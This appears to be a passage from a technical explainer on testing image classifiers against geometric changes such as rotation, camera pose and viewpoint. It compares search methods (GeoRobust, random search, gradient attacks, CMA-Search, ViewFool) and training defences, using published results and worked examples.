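A grid uses as many runs on harmless parts of the range as on dangerous ones. GeoRobust, the tool that Wang and colleagues built on the DIRECT algorithm, concentrates its runs without restricting them to one neighbourhood.

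As an example with invented numbers, suppose the tool searches only over rotation, from −30° to 30°. It first tests the unaltered picture at 0° and finds a margin of 0.50. It then divides the range into three equal boxes and tests the centres of the other two, finding margins of 0.40 at −20° and 0.30 at 20°. Because the boxes are equally wide, the most promising is the one with the lowest margin, around 20°. The tool divides that box into thirds and finds margins of 0.38 at 13.3° and 0.25 at 26.7°.

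There are now two candidates. The small box around 26.7° has the lowest margin so far, but it extends only 3.3° either side of its centre. The large box around −20° has a higher margin at its centre but extends 10° either side, so more could be hiding in it. If the margin can change by at most k per degree, the lowest values the two boxes could contain are

small box: 0.25 − 3.33·k
large box: 0.40 − 10·k

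The small box is more promising if k is below 0.0225, and the large one is if k is above it. Since k is unknown, the tool divides both. It keeps searching near the best point found so far while also dividing large boxes it has barely explored. In this example, a gradient run that started at 0° would probably have moved toward 20° and never tested −20°.

Ordinary DIRECT divides only the best box of each size. Wang and colleagues let it divide several of each size at once, because a graphics processor can classify a batch of pictures in little more time than a single one. They tested this version on a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Rotations could reach 20°, shifts 22.4 pixels and changes of scale 10%. The table gives the remaining accuracy and, in brackets, the number of classifier runs per picture.

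| What could change | GeoRobust | Random draws | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% (667) | 58% (2,000) | 58% (2,000) |
| Rotation and shift | 46% (1,187) | 51% (6,000) | 49% (10,000) |
| Rotation, shift and scale | 46% (1,295) | 49% (8,000) | 46% (100,000) |

With one parameter, every method found the same number of failures. With four (a shift counts as two), GeoRobust matched the grid search, which used about 77 times as many runs. Random sampling came within three points of GeoRobust but used six times as many runs. Wang and colleagues did not include a gradient attack in the comparison.

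GeoRobust also estimates how bad the worst case could be, so that a tester can decide whether to keep searching. It takes the steepest slope between any two points it has compared and uses it to estimate how low the margin might fall inside the best box. One ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 78.4%, which fell to 54.0% counting only the failures GeoRobust found, and to 31.1% counting every failure its estimate allowed for. For about 23% of the pictures, GeoRobust found no failure but could not rule one out.

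Wang and colleagues call the second figure "verified" accuracy, but the estimate is not a proof, because the steepest slope may lie between points the tool never compared, and the worst case may lie in a different box. A stricter approach computes limits on every pixel value that hold across the whole range of transformations, and a verification program then checks the network against those limits. Batten, Zheng and colleagues tightened the limits in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) and settled up to 32% more cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier methods.

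### A landing system under camera roll

In the runway study by Theau and Ducoffe, the model estimates the aircraft's position instead of predicting a label. Rolling the camera doesn't move the aircraft, so the correct answer stays the same. The attacks' objective was to maximise the distance between the estimated and true positions, and an error of more than 1,000 metres counted as a failure.

Theau and Ducoffe compared a gradient attack, APGD, with random search and GeoRobust on 100 pictures of runways. APGD is a strong version of projected gradient ascent that shortens its steps when progress stalls. When only roll could change, they tried limits from 2° to 30° in each direction. APGD did no better than random search, and GeoRobust found the most failures at every limit.

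They then also let contrast vary from 0.7 to 1.4 times its original value, and limited roll to 10°. With up to five seconds per picture, APGD's median error levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds. When they widened the limits to 30° of roll and 0.4 to 2.5 times the original contrast, GeoRobust made the system fail on nearly every picture.

The study also measured how much roll the system could tolerate at different distances. Within about 2,600 metres of the runway, GeoRobust needed about 15° of roll to cause failures on 90% of the pictures, an amount Theau and Ducoffe associate with heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres. At medium and long range it needed about 30°. At most distances, APGD did not reach 90% even with 45° of roll, so a tester relying on it would have judged the system much safer than it was.

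APGD may have performed poorly partly because of how the study scored missed runways. If the network failed to find the runway or all four of its corners, the study set the position error to 5,000 metres. The score therefore jumps when the network loses the runway and stays constant beyond that point. The gradient can't be used to predict this jump, but a random draw or the centre of a box can land beyond it. Tracking the network's confidence in the runway might have led APGD towards these failures.

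A missed runway differs from a wrong position because the system can at least report that it has no answer. Counting the two failures separately would show how often the search found errors that give a pilot no warning. For roll alone, a sweep from −30° to 30° in 1° steps needs only 61 pictures and would show both kinds.

### Training on the worst of ten draws

The usual defence is to train the classifier on the pictures an attack produces. For pixel attacks, that means running a gradient attack on every training picture. Engstrom and colleagues instead used worst-of-10, drawing ten random transformations of every picture at each training step and training the classifier on the one with the highest loss. The table compares this with standard training and with training on one random transformation per picture, all within the same 30° range.

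| Training | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% | 65.96% |
| Worst of 10 | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% | 76.14% |

On MNIST, training with one random transformation per picture was nearly enough to protect the classifier against the grid search. On ImageNet, it hardly helped and lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points, while worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under the grid search by 21 points without that drop. Training against pixel attacks left the CIFAR-10 classifier with only 6.02% accuracy under the grid search and made the MNIST classifier worse than it was without such training, at 1.20%.

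Engstrom and colleagues also ran the classifier on several random transformations of each input picture at test time and chose the label by vote. Together with worst-of-10 training over a wider range (up to 40°), this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid search from 71.15% to 81.52%.

A gradient test can also be misleading for classifiers trained on random transformations. A grid search over rotations and shifts halved the accuracy of one such ImageNet classifier, but the gradient attack left it almost unchanged, at 66.05% compared with 65.96% on unaltered pictures.

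Gradients can still be useful in training. Yang and colleagues compared worst-of-10 training with training on their five-step gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, without an added penalty, worst-of-10 was slightly better, with 71.2% accuracy under the grid against 69.7%. When they added a penalty that grows as the classifier's outputs for a picture and its transformed version diverge, one version of it raised worst-of-10 to 75.9% and the gradient attack to 77.8%. Doubling the number of draws to 20 added less than a point.

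An attack that moves at most 1.5° may work in training because it starts from so many random positions. Yang and colleagues trained for 80,000 steps of 64 pictures each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the classifier saw each one about 100 times, and each time the attack began at a new random angle and shift. These starts covered the range of angles and shifts during training, and the gradient steps only needed to make each example a little harder.

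Barbany Mayor tried to improve on random draws by storing the worst transformation of each training picture from one pass to the next. With 50 draws per step, this gave 90.1% accuracy under the grid on MNIST, compared with 87.2% for worst-of-10 training, but took about five times as long. With six parameters the method became unreliable, and one of three training runs did much worse than the others.

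Worst-of-10 is less suitable for measuring how robust the finished classifier is. In the six-parameter experiment, the classifier trained on the worst of ten draws scored 75.9% when the test also used ten draws per picture, but only 39.6% when it used 100.

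## Familiar objects in unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues tested how Inception-v3 labels familiar objects at almost any angle and distance by using three-dimensional models instead of photographs. It mislabelled the objects in most random poses. They then looked for poses that would produce particular wrong labels, which is harder, and compared random search with two kinds of gradient descent.

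### Millions of random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty are vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and the other ten include a traffic light and an umbrella. To check the quality of the renders, they rotated each upright object in place in 30° steps at three ordinary distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these views correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs, so poor rendering can't explain most of the later failures.

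The random search sampled yaw (turning on the spot), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways) from the full circle. It also sampled the object's depth and position in the frame. Each object appeared against a plain grey background in a million poses under each of three light levels. The share of correct labels ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella, with a median of 3.09%. Alcorn and colleagues say lighting would not change their conclusion, since accuracy was low at every level. But an object's accuracy typically differed by 2.29 percentage points between levels, which is a lot compared with the median.

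Together, the 30 objects received 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the wrong answers to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.7 included 797 different labels. This variety is surprising because the search can't change an object's shape or surface. Some of the 990 labels may still be very hard to find, since with three million poses per object, even a label that appears once in a million poses has a 95% chance of turning up.

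### Failures on every side

Alcorn and colleagues also measured how far an object has to move before the classifier fails. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 labelled correctly. They then changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values from its full range. The table gives medians across the objects.

| Parameter changed | Share of new values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
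|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

These distances were measured from random starting poses, not from a familiar view. Correct poses fill so little of the range that many of the starting poses were probably already close to a failure. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) turned objects by up to 10° from their usual pose, and five newer networks still labelled between 91% and 100% of the pictures correctly.

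Alcorn and colleagues plotted the classifier's answers as they varied the pitch and roll of 15 four-wheeled vehicles, and found that it recognised them only in small patches of the range. It got all 15 vehicles wrong in 83% of the sampled poses. Confident errors were spread almost evenly across the range of every parameter, while correct answers clustered at certain rotations and where the object was close to the camera.

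Here the model is right only in small, isolated regions of poses, whereas in the invented bus examples it was right at most angles and a local search could get stuck before reaching a failure. An attacker who will accept any wrong label hardly has to move from the starting pose, because failures lie both near it and far from it. For a typical object, a single random pose produces a wrong label about 97% of the time. An untargeted test on these objects would therefore reveal little about whether local or global search is better.

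### Searching for a chosen wrong label

A targeted attack is a better test because each wrong label may occur in only a small part of the range. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues chose the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had found most often. They tried each of three methods 50 times per label.

Every attempt began with a global search. The program drew ten random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced depths. Of these 300 poses, it kept the one for which the classifier gave the target label the highest probability. The random method then drew more poses from a range of depths set by the two most promising ones. The other two methods started from the best pose and followed a gradient. One estimated the gradient by finite differences with the ordinary renderer, and the other took it from a differentiable renderer. All three methods had 100 iterations.

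| Method after the global start | Median share of attempts that hit the target | Median highest probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random poses | 78% | 0.29 |
| Descent with finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Descent with the renderer's gradient | 32% | 0.22 |

The 92% therefore measures a global search followed by local refinement. None of the attempts started from an ordinary view of the object, so the experiment doesn't show how often descent from such a view would have failed to reach the target label. Alcorn and colleagues also don't report how many of the starting poses already had that label, so we can't tell how much the descent added.

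The methods ran for the same number of iterations, but finite-difference descent used more renders. Random search needs one render per iteration, while finite differences over nine parameters need 18. Including the 300 renders used for the starting point, random search used about 400 renders per attempt and finite-difference descent about 2,100.

Repeating the random search might have used the extra renders better. If attempts are independent and one random search hits a given label 78% of the time, two searches both miss it with a probability of 0.22², or about 5%. At least one would therefore hit it about 95% of the time with 800 renders in total, compared with 92% for descent with 2,100.

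That calculation applies to a typical target in this experiment. The choice of targets favoured random search, because Alcorn and colleagues picked the labels it had found most often. For a label that one random search finds only 10% of the time, at least one of five searches would succeed 41% of the time, and descent might do better. Descent also reached higher probabilities, because it can start from a poorer pose and improve it, whereas a random draw has to land close to the best one.

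A later student project at Carnegie Mellon reports a clearer advantage for gradients in searching over camera poses for errors in models that estimate depth from a picture. Gradient ascent found worse errors than random sampling or an evolution strategy, and found them faster. Errors in a depth estimate can grow gradually as the camera moves, so the gradient may be a better guide to them than to a change of label.

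### How far 100 steps can go

The learning rate was 0.001, so each step changed a parameter by 0.001 times its slope. Over 100 steps, a parameter whose slope has an average size of g can change by at most

100 × 0.001 × g = 0.1·g

Over 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, a slope of 1 per radian turns the object by 0.1 radians, or about 5.7°. Storing each angle as a cosine and a sine makes little difference for small steps. A steeper slope turns the object further but also lowers the loss faster, and the loss cannot fall below zero. Each step down a slope of g lowers the loss by about 0.001·g², so 100 steps lower it by about 0.1·g². Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, that probability has to grow by a factor of e^(0.1·g²).

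| Average slope | Furthest rotation | Furthest change in depth | Growth in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | 0.1 units | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 17° | 0.3 units | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 29° | 0.5 units | 12 times |
| 10 | 57° | 1 unit | 22,000 times |

The last row is not realistic for most runs. Each run started from the best of 300 poses for its target label, which was one of the object's most common wrong labels, so the target's starting probability was probably well above 1 in 22,000. If it grew 12-fold to reach the median of 0.41, it started at about 0.034. Most runs therefore probably turned the object by less than 30°.

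With these settings, descent could not have turned an upright bus upside down. Doing so in 100 steps would take an average slope of about 31 per radian, so the loss would have to fall by about 99. Even if the target's probability starts at one in a million, the loss starts at only about 14. The small step size and the 100-step limit would keep this search close to its start even on a landscape without local optima.

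The limit on depth is just as strict. Depth could vary over 28 units, but a slope of 5 moves the object by half a unit, less than 2% of the range. Alcorn and colleagues had noticed that depth strongly affects the classifier's output, and they designed the starting search to cover it evenly. Without that search, descent could rarely have corrected a bad initial depth.

### Gradients from the renderer

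The 32% hit rate for descent through the differentiable renderer is not directly comparable with the others, as Alcorn and colleagues warn in the supplementary materials for *Strike (with) a Pose*. The differentiable renderer drew the scene differently, and they had to adjust its lights by hand to imitate the ordinary renderer and divide the objects into about 15 times as many triangles to get similar detail. Its gradients are also only approximate where one surface covers another, but the hit rate doesn't establish that these errors made descent worse than random search.

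A fairer test would compare the renderer's own gradients with finite differences, using the same renderer for both. Alcorn and colleagues say they did this in preliminary experiments and found finite differences more stable and effective, but they give no figures. This supports their view that the renderer's gradients were the problem, since both searches would have used images from the same renderer.

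To reduce the effect of the noise, they described each pose as 50 successive rotations and then one shift, and let the gradient adjust them all. This raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps, which may have been partly because the steps were longer. If all 50 rotations start near zero and turn the object the same way, small changes to each add up to a change 50 times as large. A test with a single rotation and a larger learning rate would have separated this effect from any reduction in noise.

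They also tried rendering each object from six cameras, so that surfaces hidden from one camera could still contribute to the gradient from another. At each step, they followed the gradient from the camera with the lowest loss. With this method, the success rate fell from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat. The results of gradient descent also depended heavily on the object.

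### Other models and real photographs

Poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled other classifiers. Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified, and found that AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet already misclassified 99.67% of ordinary random poses, so its error rate could hardly rise on the selected ones. The wrong labels are better evidence that the networks fail in similar ways. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors and AlexNet in 10.1%, far more often than if they had guessed randomly among 1,000 labels.

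YOLOv3, which finds objects in a picture and labels them, did somewhat better. On 13 of the objects, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Its accuracy ranged from 0.3% for the school bus to about 70% for a pair of jeans. YOLOv3 has only 80 labels, and some are broader than ImageNet's. For example, "car" is correct for both the beach wagon and the police van.

Alcorn and colleagues then checked whether the failures were specific to rendered pictures. They found 150 photographs online that Inception-v3 misclassified and rendered their own 3D models in the same poses. The classifier also got 98.3% of the renders wrong when the photographs showed unusual poses. It got about 45% right when the photographs looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures, which suggests that something other than the pose had caused many of the errors on those photographs.

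### Retraining on the failures

Training on the failures helped only with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified poses of each of the 30 objects. The table gives its median error on random poses of those objects and of seven new objects from the same classes.

| Objects | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
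| Seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

With only one object for each class, the network could learn the paint or markings of a particular bus instead of what buses look like from unusual angles. Alcorn and colleagues also point out that the network could use the plain grey background to recognise that a picture showed one of the 30 added classes. A random guess among 30 classes is wrong 96.7% of the time, so the 89.2% error on new objects is only slightly better than guessing. They suggest that training on many more objects might work, but high-quality 3D models were expensive.

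### How fair were the random poses?

Many random poses were probably hard for people too. The ordinary test views placed the object 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera. The random search drew the depth uniformly from a range of 28 units, so in at least 71% of the poses the object's centre was more than 8 units away. An object that just fills a 299-pixel picture at 4 units is about 43 pixels wide at 28 units. A person might still recognise a vehicle that small, but might not be able to tell a minibus from a minivan. These are separate ImageNet classes, and Inception-v3 had less than 1% accuracy on each.

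Other poses placed the object so close to the camera, or so near the edge of the frame, that much of it was cut off. Alcorn and colleagues show misclassified pictures that are easy to recognise, but they didn't measure how many of the random poses left the object recognisable to people. The 97% error rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails where a person would succeed.

Distance is not a problem for every object. When Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on three footballs, Inception-v3 misclassified only 4% or 5% of the poses of each. It misclassified 47% of the poses of a volleyball and 48% of those of a ping-pong ball, although many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. Balls look much the same from every side, so their better results suggest that rotation caused many of the failures on vehicles. But footballs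 also have a distinctive pattern, which may make them easier to recognise at a distance.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested rotation separately. They rendered 17 objects at a fixed size near the centre of the picture and turned each about one axis at a time, in steps of 2°. Across 38 networks, accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower on poses more than 10° from upright than on nearly upright ones. The best result came from a large network trained on 300 million images. These drops are serious but much smaller than the fall to 3.09%, so the wider range of depths and positions, and rotation about several axes at once, probably contributed heavily to the 2018 figure. Abbas and Deny also used different objects, chosen to be easy for a ResNet-50 to recognise when upright.

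Combining rotations about all three axes lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points. Shrinking the objects as well brought accuracy to between 24.5 and 78.2 points below that on ordinary views, and the best network was right only 75% of the time. For most networks, multiplying the accuracies for the separate changes gave a good prediction of accuracy on the combination. For example, a network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 75% of shrunken ones should be right on about 60% of objects that are both.

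By that rule, each extra parameter makes failures more common. Six changes that each leave a network right 60% of the time would together leave it right less than 5% of the time. Random search therefore becomes more effective with more parameters, as in the version of the six-angle example where one bad angle was enough to cause a failure. But the smallest objects Abbas and Deny tested were close to the limit of what the two researchers could recognise themselves, so it may also be unfair to count some of these errors against the network. Rotation can cause the same problem, since a jeep seen from below could be almost any car.

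### People and newer models

Ollikka and colleagues showed people and networks the same pictures of 51 objects, rendered without a background, both upright and in unusual poses, and asked them to choose between two labels for each picture. Half of the 24 people first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, before a flickering pattern replaced it. All of them then saw the same pictures again with no time limit.

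| Viewer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with no time limit were as accurate on unusual poses as on upright ones, so an unusual angle alone doesn't make a test unfair. But they only had to choose between two labels, which is easier than naming an object, and the pictures showed whole objects at a reasonable size. In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (2025), people were less accurate at recognising objects made only of dots when the objects were upside down.

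The selection of poses put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues rendered 180 random rotations of each object and used the classifier EfficientNet to select one that it classified correctly and, where possible, one that it misclassified. They left EfficientNet out of the comparison, but other networks tend to make similar mistakes. The gap between networks and people was smaller on the poses that EfficientNet classified correctly, but the five classifiers still averaged 80.0% on them, while people were nearly perfect.

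Models that do well on random poses can still fail on poses found by a search designed to find bad ones. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut an object out of a single photograph, reconstructed it in three dimensions and searched over six pose parameters with an evolution strategy. They limited the range of poses so that people could still recognise the object. GPT-4o's performance on describing the resulting pictures and answering questions about them fell by nearly 50%. The search didn't need access to GPT-4o, because its objective used only the similarity between a picture and its correct description, measured with an image encoder and a text encoder.

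Those pictures may contain faults as well as an unusual pose, because generative models rebuilt the object and blended it into the background. Ruan and colleagues found that the search often led to distorted shapes. They added a naturalness score to steer the search away from such pictures, but some of the remaining errors may still have causes other than pose.

Small objects are still difficult for models that answer questions about pictures. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply as objects shrank to about a hundredth of the picture, then levelled off. In the 2018 experiment, an object that filled the frame at a distance of 4 units would cover about a fiftieth of it at 28 units, so many of the poses in that experiment would probably be difficult for these models too.

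Newer tests often measure whether models can tell which way an object faces instead of what it is. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2025) tested 26 vision-language models on this, and the best scores were 64.2% on coarse judgements and 42.9% on finer ones. In *Object-Uni* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated an object's horizontal direction with errors of about 69°, compared with 90° for random guesses. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) adds questions about how far an object has turned and whether two pictures show the same view, and includes people's answers to a sample of them for comparison.

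A model can name a bus correctly while misjudging which way it faces, so poor scores on these tests don't imply the naming errors that Alcorn and colleagues found in 2018. The naming results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are more relevant, but both models were released in 2024. To measure how often a current model fails, a tester would have to repeat the random search on that model, using poses in which people can still name the object.

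## Camera positions found by evolution strategies

An evolution strategy draws a batch of samples around a centre, keeps the better ones, and uses them to move and reshape the distribution from which it draws the next batch. It needs only the model's output for each picture, so it works with any renderer. Two groups have used this approach to find camera positions from which image classifiers misclassify objects. The first kept its samples close to a picture that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the second spread its distribution over as many misclassified views as possible.

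### A cloud of samples around a correct picture

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) asked whether classifiers fail on the same kind of picture they were trained on. They rendered about 500,000 training pictures of ShapeNet objects in 11 categories, drawing the camera and light parameters at random from fixed ranges. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a new picture that the classifier labels correctly. It then changes either the camera or the lights within the training ranges, and stops at the first wrong label or after 15 iterations.

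CMA stands for covariance matrix adaptation. The covariance matrix describes the shape of the cloud: how widely the samples spread in each parameter, and which parameters tend to change together. In each iteration, the program renders a batch of samples and ranks them by how little probability the classifier gives the true label. If x₁ to x_k are the best samples, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the centre μ and the covariance matrix C change roughly as follows:

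new μ = Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ
new C = (1 − η)·C + η·Σᵢ wᵢ·(xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The number η sets how quickly the cloud changes shape, and the μ in the second line is the old centre. The full algorithm, which Ruan and colleagues give in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, also stretches the cloud along the path its centre has been taking and adjusts its overall size separately.

In an example with invented numbers, only the camera's yaw and pitch vary. The samples have a standard deviation of 3° in each, so both variances are 9, and the covariance is 0. The three best samples change yaw and pitch by (2°, 1°), (4°, 3°) and (6°, 5°). With equal weights, the centre moves by (4°, 3°). With η = 0.3, the variances become 11.9 and 9.8 and the covariance becomes 4.4, a correlation of 0.41. The next batch will contain more samples that raise yaw and pitch together, as the best samples did, although the program has not computed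 a derivative.

### Failures a few degrees away

The table shows how often the search succeeded and how far the successful runs moved, as a percentage of the parameters' range. The first column gives each classifier's ordinary accuracy on new pictures of the training objects. ViT and DeiT are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another. The others are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters.

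| Classifier | Accuracy | Camera: success | Camera: change | Light: success | Light: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
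| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

The camera could be up to 8 units from the object, so its position could vary by up to 16 units along each axis. 1.83% of that range is about 0.3 units, which changes the viewing direction by about 4° for a camera 4 units away. As with the poses that Alcorn and colleagues tested, finding a single failure takes only a small change.

These classifiers mislabelled between 18% and 42% of ordinary random pictures, which helps to explain why failures were so close. The transformers had the lowest accuracy and the highest attack rates, so the results don't show that transformers are easier to attack in general.

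The results also don't show how much moving and reshaping the cloud helped. The search stops at the first wrong label, which may come in the first batch, before any update. Drawing the same number of samples from the original cloud without changing it would be a useful comparison, but Madan and colleagues don't report one.

Madan and colleagues report that gradient descent through a differentiable renderer struggled to find failures in these scenes. They attribute this to the small number of parameters, which gives small effects little chance to add up. But CMA-Search found failures close to the start using the same parameters. Fine bumps in the loss or errors in the renderer's gradients may have sent gradient descent in the wrong direction, while CMA-Search partly averages out both by using many samples. The paper gives no success rate for gradient descent, so we can't say how large the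 difference was.

In another experiment, they replaced the pictures with points drawn from two separate boxes in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions and trained a network to tell the boxes apart. With small training sets, CMA-Search found an error near almost every correctly classified point. With more training data, the errors it found lay further from the starting points, until many runs found none inside the box. Vision models may or may not follow the same pattern. If they do, more training data will remove the nearby failures first, and a search around one picture will find fewer and fewer failures.

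### A distribution of harmful viewpoints

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, looked for a whole distribution of camera positions that fool a classifier. For each object they trained a neural radiance field, the kind of scene model described earlier, on 100 pictures from different sides. They then searched over three camera angles and three shifts, with yaw covering the full circle. Their search solves

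maximise E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ·H(p)

Here v is a viewpoint drawn from the distribution p, R(v) is the picture from that viewpoint, and E is the average over p. H(p) is the entropy of p, the average of −log p(v), which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would always return the worst viewpoint, because an average can't exceed the maximum.

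ViewFool keeps each of the six viewpoint parameters inside its allowed range by drawing a number u from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then setting the parameter to v = a·tanh(u) + b. Here tanh maps any number into the interval from −1 to 1, a is half the width of the allowed range, and b is its middle. Each parameter has its own μ and σ.

A neural radiance field is differentiable, so in principle the slope could come from the chain rule. Dong and colleagues calculated that this would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a picture of 400 by 400 pixels. They therefore estimated the slope from samples. If N(u) is the normal density, the average loss changes with the centre at the rate

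∂E[L]/∂μ = ∫ L(u)·(∂N/∂μ) du = ∫ L(u)·N(u)·(∂log N/∂μ) du = E[L·∂log N/∂μ]

The middle step uses the fact that the derivative of log N is the derivative of N divided by N. The same steps work for σ. If we write each sample as u = μ + σ·ε, where ε is a standard normal random number, the derivatives of log N are ε/σ and (ε² − 1)/σ. The two slopes are therefore

centre: E[L·ε] / σ
width: E[L·(ε² − 1)] / σ

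The program can estimate both from the losses of a batch of samples, without a gradient from the renderer or the classifier. The centre moves towards the side with the higher losses. The second formula gives positive weight to samples more than one standard deviation from the centre and negative weight to nearer ones, so high losses beyond that distance widen the distribution and high losses within it narrow it.

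Without the entropy term, the search would collapse. Once the centre is on a peak of the loss, the samples nearest to it have the highest losses, so σ keeps shrinking. The entropy of a normal distribution grows with log σ, so the entropy term adds a slope of about λ/σ, which becomes very large as σ approaches zero and stops σ from shrinking further.

ViewFool also uses a form of natural gradient, which multiplies the slope for the centre by σ² and the slope for the width by σ²/2. This keeps the steps from growing out of control when σ is small. It scales only the loss this way, not the entropy, so at σ = 0.1 the entropy counts 200 times as much in the width's update as λ suggests. This may explain why very small values of λ had a visible effect.

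### A failure beyond a dip

Suppose the camera angle is the only parameter and the search starts at 0°. The loss is 0.3 on a harmless plateau from −40° to 10°, 2.0 in a failure region from 40° to 60°, and 0.1 everywhere else. A search that takes small steps has no slope to follow on the plateau, and it would have to cross 30° of lower loss to reach the failure region.

The table gives the slope of the average loss as the centre moves to the right, for two standard deviations and two versions of the failure region. For simplicity, the samples are angles drawn directly from a normal distribution.

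| Standard deviation | Failure from 40° to 60° | Failure from 49° to 51° |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | −0.0022 | −0.0022 |
| 30° | +0.0055 | −0.0007 |

With a standard deviation of 5°, almost no samples reach the failure. Their losses differ visibly only because some samples on the right lie beyond the hill, where the loss is lower, so the centre moves left, away from the failure. With 30°, about 7% of the samples land in the wide failure region. Their high losses outweigh the effect of the hill, and the centre moves right across the dip. The distribution also tends to widen at first, because these samples lie more than one standard deviation from the centre.

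The narrow failure is just as severe but contributes only a tenth as much to the slope, so the centre moves left even if the average is exact. In practice, the program estimates the average from a batch, and in a batch of 50 samples there is a 72% chance that none lands in the narrow region.

However, the first batch has a 28% chance of containing a misclassified picture from the narrow region. A tester who saves every misclassified sample would keep that failure even though the distribution later moves away from it. ViewFool's reported results would omit the failure because they come from the final distribution and its centre.

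### What ViewFool found

Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on 100 3D models of objects from ImageNet classes. Each search used 100 iterations of 50 samples, or 5,000 renders, and took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier misclassified with λ = 0.01. The last row uses the same viewpoint as the row above, rendered from the original 3D model instead of the neural radiance field.

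| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.98% | 47.52% |
| Samples from the learned distribution | 88.79% | 82.14% |
| Centre of the distribution | 98% | 92% |
| Centre, original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

The random row shows how often a single random view fails, averaged over 100 views of each object. Random search would score much higher if it were judged on finding at least one failure per object. If every object failed on 54% of random views, three draws would find a failure 90% of the time. Failure rates differ between objects, but most of the objects that ViewFool fooled had probably already failed on at least one of the 100 random views, which take a small fraction of the computation to test. ViewFool's advantage is that it finds a region where nearly every view fails, which is useful to someone who can't place a real camera exactly.

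The entropy term made these regions wider. For ResNet-50, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of the yaw from 4.6° to 21.6°. The share of failing samples fell from 92.01% to 88.79%, because a wider distribution includes some views that the classifier gets right. At the centre of the distribution, the classifier failed on 98 objects instead of 96. Dong and colleagues say this shows that the entropy term helps the search escape poor local optima, but they ran each search only once, and a difference of two objects could be due to chance.

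They also photographed eight real objects with a phone, built a radiance field of each, and filmed the objects from around the viewpoints that the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a school bus and a keyboard. It correctly classified every frame of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side, like the footballs in the earlier pose experiment.

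Dong and colleagues published ImageNet-V so that others could test their classifiers without running the search. It contains 10,000 pictures, with 100 views of each of the 100 objects. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested labelled between 70% and 80% of ordinary views correctly, but the best on ImageNet-V, a large transformer, scored 49.85%. Training against pixel attacks didn't produce good results on ImageNet-V, just as it hadn't on rotated photographs.

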